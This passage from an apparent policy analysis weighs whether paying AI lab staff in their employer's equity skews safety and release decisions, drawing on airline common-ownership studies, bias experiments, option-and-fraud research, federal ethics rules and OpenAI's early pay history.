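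Other economists dispute these results. The original measure of common ownership combines airline ownership with each airline's market share on a route, and market shares can move with fares for many other reasons. In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) tested the two parts separately. The link to fares remained when they combined real market shares with made-up ownership data, but disappeared when they combined real ownership data with made-up market shares. The link was also much weaker when they assumed that shareholders lose either their control of a bankrupt airline or their claim on its profits. This assumption matters because at least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters they studied.

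Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the made-up ownership measure was strongly correlated with market shares, so the test hadn't separated ownership from market shares. Tecu (2021) points out in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* that leaving out the bankruptcy periods makes the original result stronger. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer had earlier used different models and concluded that common ownership doesn't raise fares. Tecu fairly objects that failing to find an effect in one analysis doesn't prove there is none, but this objection doesn't establish that the effect exists.

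In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives (2025) used airline data from 2001 to 2019 to distinguish owners of one industry from owners of the whole market, a difference like the one between an AI-sector basket and a broad index. For each airline, they measured how much weight its shareholders' other holdings should lead it to give to other airlines and, separately, to S&P 500 companies outside the industry. To avoid the dispute over market shares, they based some of their estimates on versions of both measures that exclude them.

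Fares rose with the weight on other airlines and fell with the weight on companies in other industries. At average values, the most detailed of those estimates imply that the first effect raised fares by about 6.7% and the second lowered them by about 4.8%, for a net increase of less than 2%. The two weights are highly correlated (0.904), so it is hard to be sure of either effect on its own. Still, the directions fit the theory, and Azar and Vives found the same directions when they looked only at ownership changes caused by mergers between financial institutions.

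Common owners may also change how companies pay their managers. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2022), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, studied US listed companies from 1992 to 2019. They measured how much a chief executive's wealth changes when the company's value doubles, as a multiple of a year's pay. This measure was 10.5% lower at companies at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at those at the 25th. For an average chief executive at a large company, a 50% rise in the company's value adds about $148 million, so the 10.5% difference amounts to about $15.5 million.

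To check that ownership was causing this, Antón and colleagues looked at what happened when the S&P 500 added a company's competitor. Index funds that already owned the first company then had to buy the competitor, but the first company's shareholders stayed the same. Over the following years, the pay of the first company's chief executive became less sensitive to the company's performance than pay at companies in other industries. They also found a weaker link between common ownership and pay for executives below the chief executive, who presumably have less effect on competitors.

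By the same measure, the researcher with $10 million in employer shares and a $2.5 million annual package has a sensitivity of 4, compared with about 20 for the average chief executive in the study. The AI-sector basket would lower the researcher's sensitivity to 1, a 75% cut that is far larger than any reduction common owners seem to have caused.

### Why staff are different from these investors

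Big investors can influence a company from outside by voting on directors, approving executives' pay and talking to management. Tecu lists these as ways for common ownership to soften competition. Antón and colleagues argue that investors may not need to do anything deliberately to have this effect, as long as they don't press managers to compete as hard as the owner of a single company would.

Lab staff have few of these powers. An engineer with a $10 million basket has too few votes to make rival companies compete less aggressively, and the employer's other shareholders still want it to win. If investors had a large effect only through these powers, paying ordinary staff in baskets would achieve little. But some employees run the safety tests and recommend release dates, which no fund manager does. Their holdings can affect those decisions directly, without a vote or an executive's bonus.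 The holdings are also a large part of their wealth, whereas an asset manager earns only a small fee on its clients' shares.

A lab's founders most resemble the investors in the airline studies because they have both votes and executive power. Anthropic's founders could keep their special voting share while exchanging their valuable stock for a diversified basket of shares. Changing what founders own could therefore matter far more than changing new grants to engineers.

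Airline pricing is also only loosely comparable to AI safety, because an airline can reverse a fare increase within a week, whereas a lab can't take back a model once others have copied it. If cross-holdings made labs less eager to undercut one another, customers might pay more for AI services, with no gain in safety unless the labs spent some of the extra time or money on it.

### Owning a piece of everything

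People who own the whole market also own the companies that an AI accident might damage. The universal-owner argument rests on this point, and investors have long applied it to pollution and other harms that one company causes to the rest. If a cyberattack carried out with a lab's model cut the value of all companies outside AI by 2%, the researcher with the broad index would lose about $103,000 on that part of the fund. A colleague with the AI-sector basket would lose nothing unless the AI companies fell too. On this view, a broad index rewards a lab's staff for avoiding harm to others as well as to the lab.

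Azar and Vives give a precise version of the argument for prices. In their model, the part of a firm's price that is profit margin, for a small industry, is roughly

margin = (market share + (1 − market share) × weight on rivals − weight on other industries) ÷ θ,

where θ measures how easily customers switch between industries. Take five equal firms, each with a 20% market share, and set θ to 3. With separate owners, the margin is 6.7% of the price. If the owners also hold rivals, so that the weight on rivals is 0.5, it rises to 20%. If the weight on other industries is 0.5 as well, it falls to 3.3%. Owners of the whole economy gain when one industry expands and sells more cheaply, because its customers then have more to spend on what their other companies make.

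A universal owner wants AI companies to avoid harming everyone else, but also wants cheap and plentiful AI to raise profits at other companies. If the second motive is stronger, staff paid in a broad index may favor fast deployment even though little or none of their wealth is in their own lab. An index also measures only the value of companies. If firms replaced half their workers with AI and kept the savings, the index might rise while many people became poorer.

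The argument is weakest for the largest catastrophes. Diversification protects an investor because some companies do well when others do badly, but neither a diversified portfolio nor cash would be worth anything to its owner after human extinction.

A broad index does reduce how much a pause costs the holder. Suppose that continuing would carry some chance of a catastrophe that makes all assets worthless, and that a joint pause would remove the danger completely. Someone who held the AI-sector basket and considered only their expected wealth would favor the pause if the chance of catastrophe were above 30%, because the pause costs 30% of the basket's value. With the broad index, the threshold is 14.6%. With cash, which loses nothing in a pause, any chance of catastrophe would be enough. Like the 20-point threshold for employer shares in a lone delay, these figures leave out the wish to stay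 alive.

### Getting from shares into funds

The simplest method for new pay is an index-linked grant, held in an account whose value tracks a fund. In the United States, an employee generally pays income tax on the account when it pays out, as with a cash bonus, and the payment dates normally have to be fixed in advance. OpenAI took a more direct approach with some of its early staff by giving them stock in outside companies.

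The lab should buy shares in the fund to cover the grants, or it will owe its staff more money whenever the market rises. Replacing OpenAI's 2025 equity pay, which averaged $1.5 million per person for about 4,000 people, would take $6 billion a year in cash. If the lab keeps the fund shares on its own books and goes bankrupt before the grants vest, employees may have to claim what they are owed alongside its other creditors, as they would for a deferred bonus.

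An AI-sector basket is harder to build than a broad index because no ordinary fund can buy enough shares in labs that are still private. The lab could base the account on the price in a rival's latest funding round, but that price is often months old. Chipmakers' shares are easier to buy but a poor substitute, because chipmakers profit when any lab spends money on computers. A basket full of their shares would tie staff's pay to the pace of the whole industry even more directly than shares in labs would.

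A lab that wants to keep granting stock units can automatically sell each employee's shares as they vest and put the money in a fund. This adds little tax in the United States, because employees owe income tax on the full value of the shares when they receive them, whether or not they sell. If they sell the same day, they have almost no further gain to tax.

However, automatic sale leaves unvested shares exposed to a fall in the share price. After two years, an employee with a four-year, $6 million grant still has $3 million unvested, even if they have sold all their vested shares. A single delay that cuts the share price by 20% would cost them $600,000. An index-linked grant avoids this because its value does not follow the employer's share price.

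Tax is a much bigger obstacle for people who have held their shares for years. If the researcher's $10 million in shares cost them $1 million, selling them all produces a $9 million gain. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, they would owe about $2.1 million before state tax, slightly more than the $2 million they would lose in a lone delay. They would owe tax on a later sale anyway, so selling early really costs them closer to what they could have earned on the $2.1 million in the meantime. Many people will still see a definite tax bill today as worse than a possible fall in the share price.

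An exchange fund can postpone the tax. Several investors, each with a large holding in one company, put their shares into a partnership and receive a stake in the whole pool. They generally owe no tax when they join, but they usually have to stay about seven years to leave with a diversified set of shares. The fund also has to hold around a fifth of its assets in things like real estate. If most of the other members work in technology, the pool may hold a lot of AI stock.

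Exchange funds couldn't absorb the stock of a lab's whole staff. If Anthropic's staff contributed half of their $232 billion in stock to funds that limited each company to 5% of the pool, those funds would need about $2.2 trillion in shares from other people. Exchange funds could work for a few founders or members of a release committee, but other staff would have to sell and pay the tax, or give shares away.

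None of these methods stops an employee from buying AI shares again. An employee paid $2.5 million a year, mostly in salary, could put all of it into the employer's stock, and the lab would have spent a lot of cash without changing that employee's incentives. To prevent this, the lab could forbid staff to buy shares in AI companies, funds that specialize in AI, or options and other contracts tied to their prices. It would also need to cover spouses' accounts and check brokerage statements, as many banks already do with their employees.

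A ban like that is intrusive, so it makes the most sense for the few people who decide on releases. They may also know about a delay before the public does and could profit by buying rivals' shares. Insider-trading law may already forbid that, but a clear company rule is easier to follow.

### The US government's rules on funds

Federal officials already work under similar rules. A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, forbids executive branch employees from taking part in official matters that affect their financial interests, unless an exemption applies. An official with too large an interest can sell it, obtain a waiver or stay out of the matter.

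The exemptions cover diversified funds whatever their size, but limit holdings in sector funds, which concentrate on one industry. An official can hold up to $50,000 in total in a single industry's sector funds without risking liability, according to the Department of Commerce's *Sector Mutual and Exchange Traded Funds (Sector Funds)* (2023). The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) introduced the sector fund exemption and raised the limit for individual securities from $5,000 to $15,000 in matters that affect them.

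A lab that copied these limits would treat an AI-sector basket as a conflict of interest. The researcher's $10 million basket is 200 times the sector-fund limit, and even the $2.5 million of employer shares inside it is 167 times the limit for individual securities. The lab could let release committee members choose, as officials can, between selling down to the limit and taking no part in the decision.

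The federal categories fit AI badly, though. The Office of Government Ethics' *Sector Mutual and Exchange Traded Funds (Sector Funds)* lists software funds as examples of sector funds, but S&P 500, technology and information technology funds as examples of diversified ones. By Bianco's count, $10 million in an S&P 500 fund now includes about $4.9 million in AI-related companies. That is almost a hundred times what an official may hold in a sector fund, yet the rules don't restrict it. A lab would do better to limit the amount of AI stock in a fund than to rely on the fund's label.

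Section 1043 of the tax code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, also lets officials who have to sell put off tax on the gain. They need a certificate of divestiture and must buy US government debt or an approved diversified fund within 60 days. If the researcher qualified and moved the whole $10 million into such a fund, they wouldn't owe the $2.1 million in federal tax until they sold the fund. If they reinvested only $8 million, they would owe tax now on $2 million of the gain.

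Lab staff don't qualify, because the provision covers people in government and their immediate families. Congress could extend it to employees who make safety decisions at AI companies, which would remove much of the tax penalty for giving up their shares. Congress would probably want an outside body to issue the certificates, since a lab that issued its own could turn an ethics rule into a tax break for its richest employees.

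## Experiments and company studies on whether owning shares changes conduct

The case for changing how labs pay their staff depends on the claim that owning shares in their employer changes how people act. No published study has tested this by giving some AI researchers shares and others cash. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge a question after one side has hired them, and from data on companies that gave ordinary employees either a lot of equity or very little.

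### Valuing a company for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can argue for one side and then give an honest private opinion. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same packet about a company, E-Settle. The buyer and seller each estimated its value. Each agent then wrote a report, which both sides saw, endorsing their client's estimate or suggesting changes to it.

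Each agent also gave an estimate that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked for an impartial figure and paid an extra $3 to agents who came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors.

Even with this payment for accuracy, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents could also bet on their own accuracy and win $6 if they came within $1.5 million, but those who took the bet were no closer to the experts than those who didn't. Most knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million, but their estimates were $2.9 million or $3.6 million too high (the paper's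 text and table give different figures).

The agents were also paid in different ways. Some received a flat $9, others received $3 plus 50 cents for each $1 million by which the final price favored their client, and the rest received $3 plus up to $10 in "future business" that the client could choose to award. The type of pay made no significant difference to the bias in private estimates. Even agents on the flat fee favored their client, though they gained nothing by doing so. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to someone with a clear interest swayed the agents more than money did. If that holds at an AI lab, staff paid only a salary would still lean toward their employer's view of a model.

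But the experiment was much too small to show that pay doesn't matter, with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay. Judging from the spread of their estimates, the margin of error on the difference in bias between two types of pay was roughly $8 million, as large as the gap between the two sides. If performance pay had increased the bias by half, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

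Pay did change what agents said in public. Only 17% of agents hoping for future business endorsed their client's figure unchanged, and two thirds of the changes they suggested made it more extreme. About half of the other agents endorsed the figure unchanged. A lab employee who hopes for a promotion is in a similar position, whether or not they own shares.

The agents' private bias may also have come from wanting to stay consistent with the public report they had just written. If so, the result would still have some relevance to labs, because lab staff make public commitments too. Someone who has promised customers a launch date may be a poor judge of whether to keep it, even if they own no shares in the lab.

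Another experiment paid all the agents a flat fee and varied how well they knew their clients. The gap between the two sides was $5.2 million. Agents who never met their client seemed less biased. They missed the experts' figure by $1.4 million in the client's favor, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but with 56 agents the difference could easily be chance.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Those told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that they worked for an outside investor. The eight-point difference is fairly impressive, since no money depended on the answers and the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting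 firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, by Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues, likewise found in two experiments with 331 participants that a client's interests can sway business valuations.

### Reading the evidence from one side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on how self-serving bias arises. In one, people named fair pay for someone who had worked ten hours when another person had earned $25 for seven. Those who imagined working the ten hours said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined working the seven said $30.29.

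A more elaborate series of experiments randomly assigned volunteers to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and gave both sides the same long case file. They then guessed what a judge would award, with a small bonus for a close guess, and tried to negotiate a settlement. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants, so paying for accuracy again did not eliminate the bias. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle, and failing to settle cost both sides money.

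The bias shrank when people read the file before learning which side they were on. This suggests that they had given more weight to evidence that helped their side as they read, rather than adjusting an honest opinion at the end. Babcock and Loewenstein also report that having people list the weaknesses in their own case can reduce the bias. They found the same bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

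A lab can't easily hide from its staff which company they work for, but it could ask outside evaluators to read the test results before they hear what the lab wants to do. It could also ask the team that wants a release to write the case against releasing. Both measures cost far less than replacing billions of dollars in equity. It is unclear whether they would work on someone with $10 million at stake, since the volunteers had only a few dollars at stake.

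### Stock options and reporting fraud

Company data involve real money and careers. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misstate their accounts give ordinary employees more stock options and whether those options keep employees quiet. According to Columbia Business School (2016), the sample covers 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. The comparison group is every company in a large database of US executive pay that faced no such accusation. Posner (2016) reports the main figures.

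| Companies and period | Average option grant to ordinary staff, as a share of the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Companies not accused | 1.62% |
| During the misreporting, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| During the misreporting, without one | 2.44% |

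Employees at companies with a whistleblower also held options worth a total of 3.47% of the company's stock, versus 6.14% at other companies. For comparison, Anthropic's employees held 1.8 billion options at its listing, equal to roughly 10% of its shares.

Companies choose how many options to grant, which makes it hard to tell why accused companies grant more. Call and colleagues compare accused companies with other companies and with themselves in years without misreporting. The second comparison removes permanent differences, such as industry, but not the effects of things that changed when the misreporting began. For example, a company whose inflated results have raised its share price may be paying more in options only because it is hiring quickly. More than half of the gap in option grants between accused companies and the rest existed before the misreporting began, so that part can't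 be payment for silence about it.

The whistleblower comparison is even weaker. Only about 10% of the companies had a whistleblower, according to Fortune (2017), so the comparison depends on several dozen cases. Companies that grant a large part of their stock to staff may also be younger and smaller, with fewer people who could discover a fraud. The two halves of the table also can't describe exactly the same companies, because an average of 2.49% can't be higher than both 1.37% and 2.44%.

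Call and colleagues' sample includes only companies that were caught misreporting. If options silenced employees completely at other companies, those companies might never have been sued, and the true effect would be larger than it looks. Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial", as Posner notes, because they couldn't observe motives. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds several results puzzling. In the university's press release, Rajgopal said that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

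*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies that increased option pay for ordinary staff did more to manage their reported earnings. They did so by changing real business decisions, not accounting entries. (A typical example would be postponing research spending to reach a quarterly target.) Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link, and it was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely. These findings make it more plausible that equity affects ordinary operating decisions, which it would have to do to matter at a lab.

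By contrast, one experiment found no clear sign that stock options discourage whistleblowing. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft under revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people with experience of option pay to imagine a manager who receives about 80% of yearly pay in options and discovers accounting fraud by a superior. Participants rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 to 7. They averaged 5.69, while a group of 216 people whose scenario didn't mention options averaged 5.85. The difference is small and could be due to chance.

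This isn't strong evidence that options are harmless. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and 57% of the group without options had held options in real life. Participants also risked nothing by saying they would report a fraud. More worryingly, among participants whose imagined options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and 85% admitted they knew this was insider trading.

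The freedom to sell may matter as much as the amount of equity. According to Scheetz and colleagues, *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) found that managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to report wrongdoing than managers with restricted stock. Someone who can sell today may get out before bad news arrives, but someone who can't sell for years will lose money if the problem grows. A lockup could therefore give lab staff a reason to raise a problem early, but only if they expect it to come out eventually and lower the share price.

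Payments to whistleblowers could offset part of equity's effect. Posner explains that since August 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid people whose reports lead to penalties 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Nearly all of the cases in the study predate this program. For the researcher in the standard example, 10% of a $20 million penalty would make up for the loss from a lone delay. But the program covers violations of securities law, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous usually cannot claim a payment.

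### How options and shares differ

Owning options can make a person want more risk, while owning shares can make the same person want less. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $83, and a risky plan would move them to either $123 or $43 with equal probability. The average outcome is still $83, so a shareholder gains nothing on average. An option to buy a share at $83 would pay nothing if the price stayed the same, but under the plan it would pay $40 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $20.

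The shareholder may dislike the plan. The researcher with $10 million in shares would end up with either $14.8 million or $5.2 million. If every doubling of their wealth matters equally to them and they have no other savings, they would be just as happy with a guaranteed $8.8 million, so the risk in effect costs them $1.2 million.

Research before 2015 had linked executives' stock with lower company risk and their options with higher risk. *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (Bova, Kolev and colleagues, 2015) found that companies were also less risky when employees below executive level held more stock. Lepetit, Tran and Tran (2023) found a similar link at European banks from 2005 to 2019, although it depended on how much employees could affect risk and how much they stood to gain from it.

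A link like this could also run the other way, because employees may be happier to hold stock in a stable company, and a company with a steady share price may find it easier to pay them in stock. *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) addresses part of this problem using employee share plans that companies in China adopted in different years. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies that had just adopted a plan with the change at other companies over the same period. Financial fraud fell after adoption. But the companies chose when to start a plan, and a company might have started one while it was already improving its management, which could also have reduced fraud.

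Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that companies innovated more when employees below executive level held stock options. The effect seemed to come mainly from a greater willingness to take risks, and much less from the reward for good performance. It was stronger where options lasted longer, where employees mattered more for innovation and where it was harder to leave the work to colleagues. It was weaker where employees owned more stock. Innovative companies may simply prefer to pay in options, but that wouldn't obviously explain these differences.

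The distinction matters for the decision to delay a model. The next table shows how the 20% fall in share price when one lab delays alone would affect the value of one $83 share and of options with different fixed prices, if the holder could exercise them immediately. The last column gives the added chance of catastrophe below which releasing the model pays the holder more than delaying it, extending the earlier 20-point threshold for shares to options.

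| Holding | Value before | Value after a lone delay | Loss | Added chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | $83.00 | $66.40 | 20% | 20 points |
| Option at $2.91 | $80.09 | $63.49 | 21% | 21 points |
| Option at $50 | $33.00 | $16.40 | 50% | 50 points |
| Option at $65 | $18.00 | $1.40 | 92% | 92 points |

Anthropic's existing options have an average fixed price of $2.91, so the studies of stock are the better guide to their effects. That would not be true of new options granted at the market price. A lab that insists on paying in equity could at least grant stock units instead of new options, which would be much easier than moving to cash.

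In the studies by Bova and colleagues and Lepetit and colleagues, risk means risk to the company, not to outsiders, so they are not evidence that stock makes lab staff careful in the sense that matters for AI safety. A cautious shareholder might see falling behind a rival as the main danger and want to release on schedule.

### Performance and injuries at work

If equity makes people work much better, replacing it would make their work worse, apart from any effect on recruiting. Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that companies performed better after giving ordinary employees option holdings with stronger incentives. Because successful companies might simply grant more options, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many options a company grants but affects its performance in no other way. The result depends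 on that assumption, which nobody can fully test.

The gains were concentrated in companies with fewer employees, where one person's work makes more difference. Return on assets improved relative to the industry at companies that granted options broadly and declined at those that granted them to a narrower group, according to NCEO's *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*. NCEO is an employee-ownership organisation, so it has an interest in the result.

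Aboody, Johnson and Kasznik reached a less favorable conclusion by studying companies that repriced their options, lowering the fixed price after their shares had fallen. Repricing restores the incentive without a new grant. They found better performance when executives held the options but no evidence of a similar effect for other employees (Innovations Report, *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*). Repricing is also a company's choice, usually made when it is in trouble, so neither study is conclusive. But both fit the earlier calculation that ordinary employees gain almost nothing on their shares by working harder. A lab with thousands of staff probably wouldn't lose much effort by paying most of them in cash.

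The most useful recent study, *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025), found that options for ordinary staff led to fewer injuries at work. It compared companies that were more and less affected by a US accounting rule that, from mid-2005, made them record the cost of options as an expense. The rule gave companies a reason unrelated to safety to cut option grants, which makes it a better test than changes companies chose to make on their own.

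In *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, options seem to have reduced injuries by keeping experienced workers and encouraging people to cooperate. The effect was stronger where workers could more easily change jobs. The paper rules out the explanation that employees merely stopped reporting injuries, which was a concern because other studies link options with silence about fraud.

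After the same accounting rule took effect, workplace misconduct became rarer and less severe, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020), which argues that options encourage chief executives to take risks at their employees' expense. This finding is compatible with the previous one if options affect chief executives and factory workers differently. A worker can prevent an accident on their own shift and may be its victim, while a chief executive can save money by cutting the safety budget. But the rule made both kinds of option more expensive at the same time, so it is difficult to separate their effects completely.

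For an AI lab, this adds to the case for replacing equity first for the people who decide on releases. It also counts against assuming that equity makes ordinary staff careless. But workplace injuries hurt colleagues and soon cost the company money, unlike much of the harm a model might do to outsiders.

### Applying this evidence to a lab

In both the experiments and the company studies, ordinary employees and advisers, not only executives, adapted their conduct to the interests of the side they worked for. The findings on the role of pay are less consistent. In the valuation experiments, belonging to one side was enough to bias people, and performance pay had no detectable additional effect. In the company data, conduct varied with equity, but the direction depended on what benefited the holder. Options were associated with more silence about fraud and more innovation, whereas stock was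 associated with less risk and, in China, less fraud.

In the valuation experiment, an agent on performance pay earned $4 for moving the sale price by $8 million, whereas the researcher in the standard example has $2 million at stake in a delay. Larger stakes might produce more bias, or they might make the conflict so obvious that people guard against it. Moore and colleagues suggest that people notice the influence of money more easily than that of loyalty, which would make the second outcome more likely. But their volunteers noticed the bias and still failed to correct for it.

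None of these studies tests a switch from equity to cash at an AI lab. Evidence from the accounting rule comes closest, because the rule gave companies a reason to withdraw equity that staff would otherwise have received. But that equity was options, most of the employees had far less at stake than lab staff do, and the harm studied was workplace injuries.

A lab could run the missing test itself by offering a randomly chosen half of its new hires an index-linked account in place of stock units. It could then ask both halves to judge the same set of ambiguous safety results, without telling them what colleagues had decided. In the auditor experiment, the choice of client made the difference between approving 21% and 29% of accounts. If pay had an effect that large, the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 115 people in each half. Anthropic could easily find 230 participants,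 since it has grown by thousands of employees since early 2025. The lab would need to count people who turned down the offer as part of the group that received it, because those who prefer the index-linked account may have been more cautious to begin with.

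## Labs and institutes that have paid without their own equity

From late 2015 until early 2019, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give. It hired well-known researchers with cash and stock in other companies, which was close to index-linked pay. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its emails from those years public, and they show how the founders chose this kind of pay and why they gave it up.

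### The first offers

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk were planning OpenAI, Altman was running Y Combinator, an incubator that takes a small stake in each start-up it admits. In May 2015 he suggested a nonprofit whose researchers would receive "startup-like compensation if it works", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. A month later he proposed paying them a competitive salary plus Y Combinator equity, and Musk agreed. Altman expected this to remove some of the conflict of interest because the researchers' gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build", according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

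The first offer letters went out that November, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, was offering a salary of $175,000. A separate letter made each recruit an adviser to Y Combinator, in return for 0.25% of each batch of start-ups admitted while they were there.

Musk had objected two days earlier that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He preferred an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. He may have meant that staff would not profit from OpenAI's success, but that was the purpose of Altman's design. He may also have worried that researchers would spend too much time advising start-ups in return for stock. That would be a reasonable objection to Y Combinator stock, but it wouldn't apply to a broad index fund, whose value an employee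 can hardly affect.

After seeing the offer letter, Musk asked for a cash bonus that would vest over time. Staff could convert it into stock in Y Combinator or possibly SpaceX, his rocket company. By February 2016, new recruits were getting the $175,000 salary and a $125,000 annual bonus, in cash or in either company's stock. Brockman valued the Y Combinator stock by taking off 20% for each of the eight years before staff could sell it. On that basis, $125,000 of stock would eventually be worth

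$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000.

Brockman noted that this number sounded much more impressive, though the stock was hard to value exactly. Since $125,000 bought 0.12% of Y Combinator stock, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000. They could permanently exchange the stock for the $125,000 bonus, but Brockman didn't know of anyone who had.

The bonus was less neutral than the stock because managers could set it anywhere from zero to well over $125,000 after a performance review. If OpenAI delayed a project, the delay would not lower the value of stock a researcher had already received, but it might reduce their next bonus.

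### Salaries, counteroffers and departures

On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman wrote that he had heard Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked the team to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

The table combines Brockman's emails, which list what some researchers could earn elsewhere, with OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, which gives the actual pay of its best-paid staff. Siviq, a website that collects such filings, published the OpenAI filing.

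| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind | $275,000 in 2016 | joined |
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million from Facebook, a verbal offer | founding team's $275,000 and Y Combinator stock | joined |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google | about $808,000 for ten months of 2016 | joined, then returned to Google |
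| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | presumably the standard $300,000 | stayed at Facebook |

OpenAI seems to have replaced Goodfellow's Google stock with cash of equal value in his first year. The tax filing lists a $600,000 bonus in addition to his salary. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received $900,000 in salary and a $1 million bonus. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist who joined in June, received $175,000 and a $250,000 bonus. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports that these figures include signing bonuses, so they may overstate what OpenAI meant to pay each year.

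Even $1.9 million was less than Sutskever could have earned elsewhere. He told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times as much, and that others had done the same. Musk testified in 2026 that Google's founders repeatedly tried to entice Sutskever while Musk was recruiting him, according to *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*.

For less famous recruits, the pay cut was smaller. According to Metz, large technology companies were paying AI specialists with little or no industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, so OpenAI's standard $300,000 was at the bottom of the range. High cash pay wasn't enough by itself to attract good recruits. Apple was offering $550,000 in cash in early 2016, but Brockman doubted that anyone good was accepting.

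Some of the outside stock came from Altman. He testified that he had contributed $3.75 million to the nonprofit at the start and had given early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The tax filing supports the first figure, since it lists a $3.75 million loan from Altman and a donated loan balance of slightly more. The only evidence given for the stock gifts is his testimony. If they were worth at least twice the loan, they exceeded the $7.06 million OpenAI spent on pay and benefits in 2016. A founder's private holdings can supplement the pay of a few dozen people, but a lab with thousands of staff would have to buy the stock.

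OpenAI soon lost several of its leading researchers. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months. Abbeel and two other researchers left to start a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy became head of AI at Tesla. Two of OpenAI's three best-paid people in 2016 had gone by the end of 2017. Their reasons may have had little to do with money, but Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

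In 2018, OpenAI's highest earner was Schulman at $549,007, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Dario Amodei, then a research director, received $400,065. Sutskever's pay fell to $190,938, a tenth of the 2016 figure, and Brockman's was $182,570. Pay and benefits averaged about $136,000 per employee in both years, including people who worked for only part of the year. OpenAI evidently didn't respond to its losses by raising everyone's cash pay.

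Even so, OpenAI grew from 52 employees in 2016 to 113 in 2018, kept Sutskever and Schulman, and by its own account produced one of the field's two major demonstrations of a working system in five years. This is good evidence that a leading lab can hire and keep staff with cash and outside stock. But OpenAI was small then, only a few companies were bidding seriously for its researchers, and a million-dollar offer was exceptional. Its stock pay alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so the same approach would now cost far more.

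### Why OpenAI moved to equity

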